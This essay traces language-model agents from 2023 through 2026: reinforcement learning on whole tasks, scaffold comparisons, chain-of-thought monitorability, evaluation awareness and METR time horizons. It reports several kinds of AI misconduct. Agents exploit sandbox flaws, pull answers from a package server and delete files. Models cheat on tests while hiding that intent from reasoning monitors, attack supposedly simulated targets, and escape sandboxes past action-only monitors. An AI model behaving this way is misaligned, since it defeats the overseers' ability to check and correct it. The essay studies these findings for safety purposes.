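The model can learn to check its work without being told that checking is a good idea. Suppose it rechecks its work in 20% of attempts, and is right 60% of the time when it does and 30% when it doesn't. The average reward is 0.36, so attempts with a check have an average advantage of +0.24 and the others −0.06. Training therefore makes checking more common, and it does the same for planning or backtracking if they also raise the success rate. A behaviour has to occur occasionally before training can strengthen it, which is one reason to start with a model that has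 already learned from human writing.

DeepSeek trained its first attempt, R1-Zero, almost entirely by reinforcement learning. It started from an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, and skipped the usual stage of imitating good answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated), a survey, explains that all the rewards came from simple rules that compared answers, ran code and checked the format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first had the model imitate a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further imitation of the model's best answers.

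The method works best where a program can check whether an answer is correct. When OpenAI asked people to compare answers from GPT-4o and an early version of o1, they preferred o1's by a wide margin in maths, coding and data analysis, but not in some tasks that mainly involved writing.

### Training on whole tasks

Developers then extended the method from single answers to whole agent tasks, as Habryka had predicted. An attempt now consists of everything the model writes while it works, including its commands, and the reward comes at the end, so a single score may cover hundreds of steps. Useless steps that happen to be part of a successful attempt are also reinforced, and it takes many attempts for these accidents to average out.

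*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek produced enough tasks to train a model it released that September. For programming tasks, it started from public projects and its employees' sessions with coding agents. One agent checks that a project runs, picks a point in its history and designs a change for the model to make. It also specifies some tests that fail before the change and should pass afterwards, and others that already pass and should continue to. A second agent prepares an isolated copy of the project and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, another looks for flaws in the task, and a repair agent fixes them. For office work, DeepSeek built imitations of business software and recreated situations in which earlier models had failed.

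At its peak, this training needed millions of sandboxes (isolated computing environments) at once. DeepSeek changed little in the learning algorithm and credited essentially all of the gains from this stage to having more and better tasks. V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of the software engineering problems in DeepSWE, compared with 54.4% for its predecessor. Some of that improvement may come from a new design and more pre-training, but scores also rose steadily during reinforcement learning.

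Models also learn from the reward how much to think. Herd had sketched a hand-written rule for this. DeepSeek instead subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the number of reasoning tokens, and makes the penalty smaller when the user requests more effort. If the penalty for 10,000 extra tokens is 0.05, using them increases the expected reward only when they raise the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased V4.1-Flash's score on DeepSWE from 66.0% to 74.2%.

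Training on results reinforces any behavior that scores well, including cheating. DeepSeek's agents exploited security flaws in their sandboxes and got answers from a server that distributes software packages. Some deleted essential files and crashed their own environment, and DeepSeek then counted these crashes as failed attempts.

### What a scaffold does in late 2026

Because the model now does much of the planning and checking, the scaffold can be simpler than Auto-GPT. Most coding agents run a loop like this:

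```
history = [instructions, the user's request]

repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply contains no command:
        show reply to the user and stop
    result = run(the command)
    add result to history
    if history nearly fills the context window:
        summary = model("Summarise the work so far", history)
        history = [instructions, summary]
```

Unlike Auto-GPT's loop, this one has only one kind of call apart from the summary, and the model decides at each step whether to plan, act or check. A commenter used summaries in the same way in 2023 for long games of Dungeons & Dragons, and they still lose detail.

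Files make up for some of that loss. An agent can write a plan or notes to a file and read them later, and it can search a large project without loading all of it into the context window. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave an agent folders of code and transcripts in which a single test could add as many as 10 million tokens. The agent searched them with ordinary commands and read a median of 82 files in each round.

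Some scaffolds also let the model start helper agents, each running the same loop with its own history. A helper can read through thousands of lines of code and return a short answer, so the main agent's context window doesn't fill up with material it no longer needs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses helpers to search code and plan. OpenAI's Codex was closer to a plain ReAct loop when METR (2026), the successor to ARC Evals, compared the two. Both products came with long instructions, including one to keep a to-do list during long tasks.

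DeepSeek went further and trained its model to manage a team of agents. A lead agent can create teammates, send them messages and assign work on a shared task board, while all of them edit the same files. The reward combines success at the task, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for taking longer than necessary. Given eight hours on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, teams met the required standard in 30.0% of attempts and single agents in 20.4%. These results are preliminary. Both had the same amount of time, but not necessarily the same number of tokens.

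A personal agent has much the same parts as a coding agent, with tools such as a web browser, email and a calendar.

### How much comes from the model

A model needs some scaffold to run commands, but the scaffold can be very small. The core of mini-SWE-agent, which comes from the team that built SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of code. The model gets only a command line. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, the description that comes with the program, reports that the agent solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people have checked. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo with only a command line solved 11% of another SWE-bench subset. The two subsets differ in difficulty, but most of the improvement must come from the models, because the program is hardly more elaborate.

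Running several models in the same scaffold better isolates the models' contribution. SWE-bench now has a separate leaderboard that does this with mini-SWE-agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, reports that the agent's score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. The survey also found that the choice of scaffold mattered more for older models. Depending on the scaffold, GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 33.6% and 53.6%. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%.

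METR made the opposite comparison, keeping the model and changing the scaffold. It measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. Critics suspected that METR was underestimating the models by using plain scaffolds instead of commercial products. One of METR's two scaffolds is a version of ReAct. The other, Triframe, calls the model several times before each step to propose actions, and several more times to rate them.

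METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex, then repeatedly resampled the results to see how often Claude Code and Codex would do better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither product showed an advantage. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. Both products may have been at some disadvantage because they are designed for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond.

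The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, allows a similar comparison for six models. Terminus 2 is the benchmark's own plain scaffold.

| Model | In its developer's scaffold | In Terminus 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
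| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Scores were higher with the developers' scaffolds in five of the six cases, by an average of about 3 points in those five. In Terminus 2, the three Claude models' scores differ by up to 14 points, although the models came out within months of each other. The smaller gaps in the table may be partly noise. Each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, and Anthropic found that the same model in the same scaffold scored higher on an earlier version of this benchmark when the tasks had more computing resources.

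Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, estimated the shares statistically from public leaderboards. An agent's ability θ is the sum of a model effect μ, a scaffold effect γ and an effect δ for the particular pair, and its chance of solving a task depends on the difficulty b:

log(P / (1 − P)) = μ + γ + δ − b

The calculation then splits the variation in θ among the three effects. This only works if several scaffolds run the same models, and most SWE-bench entries use a model and a scaffold that appear in no other entry. Among the entries that did overlap, the model accounted for 81% of the variation, the scaffold for 14% and the pair for 5%. With only 10 models and 10 scaffolds, the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had more overlap and gave a firmer estimate of 88% for the model, 8% for the scaffold and 4% for the pair.

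Based on the Terminal-Bench figures, if an average agent has a 50% chance of completing a task, a scaffold one standard deviation better would alone raise that chance to about 62%, while a model one standard deviation better would alone raise it to about 82%.

These shares describe differences between the agents teams chose to submit. The model's share would be smaller if every team used equally good models, and the scaffold's share would be larger if some teams submitted very bad scaffolds. Teams also choose models and scaffolds together, so the figures don't strictly measure cause and effect.

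### Where a better scaffold still helped

The largest recent gap comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents under the same conditions, had tested every model in a standard scaffold called CORE-Agent. In December 2025 it published the results for Claude Code in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

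| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose to 95% after the team corrected grading errors. In CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold, it had looked worse than the older Opus. The team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. If the second explanation is right, Claude Code helped mainly by interfering less.

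Some evidence supports the first explanation. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that, on ten scenarios, Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's own agent software than in a general scaffold. DeepSeek tried to avoid dependence on a particular scaffold by training V4.1-Flash in many at once. In eight configurations, the model scored between 65.5% and 74.2% on DeepSWE. It scored highest with mini-SWE-agent, and its score with Codex was within a tenth of a point of the lowest.

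Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. The Opus gap excludes runs affected by a software defect, and falls to 14 points if they are included. The worst scaffold for Opus, ReAct, also had different web tools from the other two. Starace had turned off the models' reasoning mode, so the scaffolds with a separate planning step may have done work that the models would normally do themselves.

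*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 unpublished research tasks, also found a large gap between scaffolds. Moving a model called HY4 from one scaffold to another raised its score by 11 points, more than any switch of models within the same scaffold. But the benchmark included only three such switches, and two were between models from the same family.

Agents, as well as people, can now develop better scaffolds. Lee and colleagues had Claude Code write a scaffold, test it, study the transcripts and try again, usually for about 20 rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 62.9% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the Terminus 2 scaffold and 76.4% with the best scaffold the search found. One human-designed scaffold scored 81.8%, though Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score from the published code. They searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, which probably inflated the search's result. In a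 separate experiment that avoided this problem, the search used one small model to develop a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems. That scaffold raised five models' scores on new olympiad-level maths problems by an average of 4.7 points.

Average scores also hide some effects of the scaffold. *ReCreate* (2026) ran one model in five scaffolds on software problems. The best scaffold solved 147 problems and the five together solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. Some of this variation is luck, since five runs in a single scaffold would also have solved different problems. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent completes without raising its overall score. Scaffolds can differ much more in how many tokens they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds.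 Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, while the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times.

### What this changes in the argument of 2023

Herd was right that planning, self-checking and tools would make language models much more useful, and that the program around the model could be cheap. But this was not enough for the models of 2023, and the abilities became reliable after large laboratories trained models to use them. Herd's second premise, that the faculties greatly strengthen one another, remains largely untested because most recent experiments compare whole scaffolds rather than adding one faculty at a time.

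The third premise, that individuals and small companies could contribute, has weakened. Anyone can still write a scaffold, and several outside teams have beaten Claude Code on Terminal-Bench using Anthropic's own model, but few can run millions of sandboxes. The CORE-Bench team also pointed out that a company can train its model to suit its own scaffold, while outsiders have to adjust their scaffolds to each new model.

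Cotton-Barratt argued for a slowdown near human level on the assumption that training on measurable success would probably be slower than imitation. So far, such training has been fast where programs can check the answers, as the jump from GPT-4o to o1 shows. R1-Zero is also relevant to Christiano's argument about overhang, because it gained its reasoning ability from further training of an existing model. There was therefore an overhang in training methods as well as in scaffolds, and experiments with scaffolds alone would not have used up the overhang in training methods.

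By March 2025 Herd's definition had become broader. *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?* (Herd, 2025) counted agents with "a lot or a little scaffolding" and put the chance that this route would lead to AGI at around 60%. The broader definition fits what developers went on to build, but the prediction is less specific than the one from 2023, since it would hold even if training supplied nearly all of the abilities.

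Herd's forecast that agents would fill the internet by April 2024 was too early. In the discussion of the March 2025 post, Herd was still looking forward to "off-the-shelf agents that do interesting things". Such agents arrived first in programming. METR was experimenting with Claude Code in April 2025, and by the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cursor all had coding agents on the Terminal-Bench leaderboards. mini-SWE-agent's developers list Meta, Nvidia and IBM among its users. By that summer, agents had become ordinary tools for programmers, at least a year later than Herd expected.

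## From 2025: whether agents' reasoning stays readable

One argument for language model agents in 2023 was that people could read their steps and intervene. The shift to training agents on whole tasks has put that in doubt.

"Readable" can mean legible, faithful or necessary. Suppose an agent orders a hairbrush and writes that the brush has the best reviews. The reasoning is legible if a person can understand that sentence. It is faithful if the reviews determined the choice, rather than an advertisement at the top of the page. It is necessary if the model couldn't have chosen a brush without writing anything down. Legible reasoning can still be unfaithful, and an easy choice may need no written reasoning.

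The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

### Legible, but too long for people to read

The written reasoning of deployed models is still mostly legible, but some exceptions are stranger than R1-Zero's mixed languages. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found passages where o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, kept repeating words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" with no clear meaning.

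Another fear is that a model could write text that looks ordinary but carries a hidden second meaning, which researchers call steganography. OpenAI has seen no evidence of this in GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. In one test, Astra had to solve a maths problem during an unrelated task without alerting a monitor. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions noticed every time. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long forum post about the model, calls this a demanding test for Astra, because maths is hard to do without written working and the monitor knew what to look for.

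The amount of text is a more ordinary problem. A person would need about 40 hours to read a million tokens, and a team of agents can write that much in a day. Developers therefore have one AI monitor another's reasoning, which UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes as typical practice. People then read mainly what the monitor flags, and even that can be too much. Suppose 1 in 10,000 sessions contains serious misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 95% of these but also 1% of the other sessions. In a million sessions, it would flag about 10,100, of which 95 contain serious misbehaviour.

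### Hints that the reasoning left out

Legible reasoning may still omit what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic extended Turpin and colleagues' hint experiments to models trained to reason. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint about the answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. Another was a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

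When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. They also corrected for answers that had changed by chance. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. For the hint about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

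As Anthropic trained a model further with reinforcement learning on maths and programming, the rate rose and then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six versions of the experiment they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

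These rates cover only the cases in which a hint changed the answer, and a model can copy a hinted answer without any reasoning, so they don't mean that most written reasoning is false. The results do show that a chain of thought with no sign of improper influence is poor evidence that there was none.

The reasons a model writes down can also be bad ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a security incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people during a test. In re-creations of the test, the model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A monitor that accepted the written justification would have classed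 the attack as a harmless exercise.

### When a task forces a model to write

A language model passes each token through a fixed series of layers. Later tokens can use what the earlier layers computed for previous tokens, but a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token. A calculation with more consecutive steps than there are layers therefore requires writing some intermediate results into the text. This is the main reason to expect some of a model's reasoning to appear in its text when it works on a long and difficult plan.

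Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and other organisations. They gave two reasons for reading a model's reasoning. On hard enough tasks, the model has to use text as its working memory. On easier tasks, it may still write out its thoughts, a habit it learned from people and that further training could remove. The paper called the method useful but fragile, and recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that the EU's code of practice for AI companies has turned this recommendation into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

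*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), supported the first ground. The experiment used tasks that required written reasoning and found that the models had great difficulty hiding what they were doing. This helps to explain Anthropic's low rates, because copying a hint requires no written reasoning and the models therefore had little need to mention it.

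How much protection this gives depends on how much a model can do without writing, and that limit has risen. UK AISI measures it with maths problems, which it rates by how long a strong competition student would need. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on the institute's December post, says that Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without written working. The highest figure for any model tested earlier was about 6 minutes. When OpenAI released Astra, the institute warned that its first estimate might be too high because some of the problems could have been in the model's training data.

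A second measure is how well a model can control its written reasoning when told to, for example by leaving out a given subject. OpenAI calls this controllability, and a low score is good for monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes figures from OpenAI's system card showing that, in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Six months before Astra's release, OpenAI had concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. Recent models still struggle to control their reasoning over tens of thousands of words, and UK AISI has no figures on how often they do so without being told to.

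A model's need for a chain of thought is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Much of the work in a harmful task is harmless in itself, so a model may need to write out that work but not the harmful part. *Astra is hard to monitor* makes this objection to OpenAI's suggestion that the danger is largely limited to tasks a model can do without a chain of thought.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

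If developers penalise a model for reasoning that contains plans to cheat, they can train it to cheat without mentioning it, as well as, or instead of, training it to be honest. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns an average reward of 0.3 and cheating earns 1. If a monitor subtracts 0.8 when the reasoning mentions the cheating, cheating openly earns 0.2, less than an honest attempt, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1.

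In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could pass the tests without solving the problem, and penalised it when a monitor detected an intention to cheat in its reasoning. With strong enough training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer showed the intention.

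OpenAI has tried to avoid this by not training on the content of the reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, explains that OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good. This rule is harder to follow with agents, because their reasoning blends into tool use and messages to people and other AIs, many of which developers have to supervise. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Anthropic accidentally trained Claude models on their chains of thought, which may be why they used to have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did.

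Training can also make reasoning harder to monitor indirectly. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, so a length penalty like DeepSeek's probably removes some useful evidence as well as unnecessary text.

### Reasoning in vectors

A model could also reason without words. Inside the network, each token is represented as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. At the end of each pass, the model reduces its final vector to a single token. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits of information, while a vector of 8,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold up to 128,000. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed the final vector back into a small model as its next input, which let it take several steps without producing any text, so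 a person looking at those steps would see only numbers.

Recurrent depth is a milder change, in which the network runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. If a network has 60 layers and runs 20 of them three times, each token gets the equivalent of 100 layers. The model can then do more consecutive steps before it has to write something down. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI uses this method in part of Astra. The method is commercially attractive because it makes a model cheaper to run for the same ability.

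Astra, a deployed model, now uses a form of reasoning in vectors, but it still writes a chain of thought. The complete replacement of text is still feared but hasn't happened. People disagree about how much the change matters. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 joint paper, had moved to OpenAI by the time Astra was released. Gizmodo reports that he attributed the fall in monitorability to the model's greater intelligence, not its architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater ability explains much of the fall but argues that it can't explain all of it, because Astra is so far above the earlier trend. The post also notes that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during training, whereas OpenAI's study in March had found that further training reduced such control.

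OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, gives each side some support. Models that are better at predicting text can do more without a chain of thought, and so can models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. A developer can choose a different architecture or different training data, but can hardly stay competitive with a less intelligent model. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models grow.

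### OpenAI's main bet

Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. No satisfactory theory predicts how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, so developers have to watch what it does. If training rewards only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its written reasoning. Much of a model's extra ability also comes from that reasoning, which makes it the right thing to monitor.

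The essay then reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing". One cause is the blending of reasoning with supervised messages. Pachocki adds that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and are becoming much smarter even without writing it out. Pachocki hopes to restore some monitorability by learning how different training objectives interact, and by training monitors with direct access to the network's internal activity, so they would not depend on what the model writes. Even so, Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can progress.

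UK AISI came to a similar view from outside the companies. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) described how AI systems might become harder to monitor and investigate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The trend extends beyond OpenAI. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors.

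### Models that suspect a test

Developers look for bad behaviour mainly in tests, and a test is informative only if the model would behave the same way in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, 1,000 test runs will produce an average of 0.4 failures. If it never suspects a test in real use, 1,000 runs there will produce an average of 10.

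The 96% is a real figure, from UK AISI's work with a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It isn't comparable with Anthropic's own figures, which come from looking at activity inside the network:

| Model | What the researchers counted | Share of test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs that the model suspected a test | About 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that the suspicion affected a substantive choice | 43% |
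| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | The model considered whether it was in a test | 96% |

The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) compares the 43% with the scores of three earlier Claude models, which were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether the suspicion made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the suspicion's effect. The 96% is worrying for the same reason, though a model can consider whether a situation is a test without acting differently because of it.

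Readable reasoning is one way researchers learn that a model suspects it is being watched. During a test, Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. But a model that knows its reasoning is being read may write differently. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after they were told a monitor was present.

### Whether partly readable is good enough

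People who defend reading a model's reasoning argue that the alternatives reveal less. With an older kind of robot or game-playing agent, trained entirely by reinforcement learning, researchers can examine only its actions and weights, and they would have little more to examine in a model that reasoned in vectors. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than checking actions and outputs alone. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, before any penalty, a monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions caught 95% of the cheating, and one that saw only the actions caught 60%. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, detection improved when researchers asked the model follow-up questions and gave its new reasoning to the monitor.

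Korbak argues that Astra can sometimes get past monitors that read only its reasoning, but that the monitors OpenAI actually uses, which also see its actions, still work reliably. The worst results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. In ordinary alignment tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

Monitoring a model's actions does not fully replace reading its reasoning, however. In the weakest of UK AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, even though the institute had turned off its safeguards for this test. The monitor caught nearly all of the attempts that required the most complex actions. UK AISI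 concludes that monitoring remains useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

The comparison with other designs therefore favours language model agents, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected. But the 2023 argument also relied on people foreseeing problems. Christiano was right that models trained on whole tasks would still write understandable steps. Habryka's prediction that the steps would become less faithful fits the recent decline in monitorability, although no one has run Anthropic's hint test on enough generations of models to show a steady fall in faithfulness.

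OpenAI released Astra despite reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in the model card, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The company has promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit", but according to Gizmodo, it has not explained how it would define that limit.

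## From 2025: measuring progress and estimating timelines

Herd's prediction of short timelines was hard to check in 2023 because no benchmark covered the whole range of tasks from one-minute chores to long projects. A SWE-bench score is the share of a fixed set of problems that an agent solves, and it gives little idea of how much more the agent could do. In March 2025 METR proposed the time horizon, which puts tasks on a common scale by how long they take people. METR usually reports it for a 50% chance of success, and sometimes for 80%.

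### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result. METR pays people to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people average about five years of relevant experience. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took, so times of 4 and 9 hours give √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. Each agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating.

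Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to this decline, which can be written as

log(P / (1 − P)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply P falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, the right side is zero and P is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon.

At 80% the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, so t has to be 1.39/β doublings shorter than h. If β is 0.6, that is 2.3 doublings, and the 80% horizon is only a fifth of the 50% horizon. The table applies the formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, using two illustrative values of β:

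| Chance of success | Task length if β = 0.6 | Task length if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 6.1 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 40 minutes |

An employer who can't easily check an agent's work needs something closer to the bottom row. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

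The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task has to be one connected piece of work, so METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as separate one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

A model may always succeed at some tasks the length of its 50% horizon and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is relevant to the dispute over whether Auto-GPT's errors were random slips or steps it could not do. GPT-5 had both kinds of failure, and trying again would help only with the tasks where its results were mixed.

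### From minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, the first model in the series, had a horizon of two seconds. The time a task took people was a good predictor of whether models would complete it. METR reported at the time that the best models completed nearly all tasks that took people less than 4 minutes, and under 10% of those that took more than about 4 hours.

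In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days. The steeper trend came largely from the new mix of tasks, which lowered the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

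By then the models were approaching the limit of what the tasks could measure. In May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and added a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The table lists the models in order of release:

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
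| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR replaced this set of tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer, and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

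These results came sooner than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If a working week is 40 hours, the November figure is at the top of Cotra's range.

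The year before, the error had instead been to expect progress too soon. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that models would reach eight hours by August 2025. Opus 4.6 was the first to pass eight hours, about six months after that. Greenblatt noted that 2025 had brought no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

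### Projecting the trend to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings, which is about 15 months at 131 days per doubling and 24 months at seven months per doubling. Counting from May 2026, an agent would have an even chance of completing a month-long task by August 2027 at the faster rate and by May 2028 at the slower one.

The uncertainty in the starting point matters about as much as the uncertainty in the rate:

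| Horizon in May 2026 | Doublings needed | Time at 131 days each | Time at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 18 months | 30 months |
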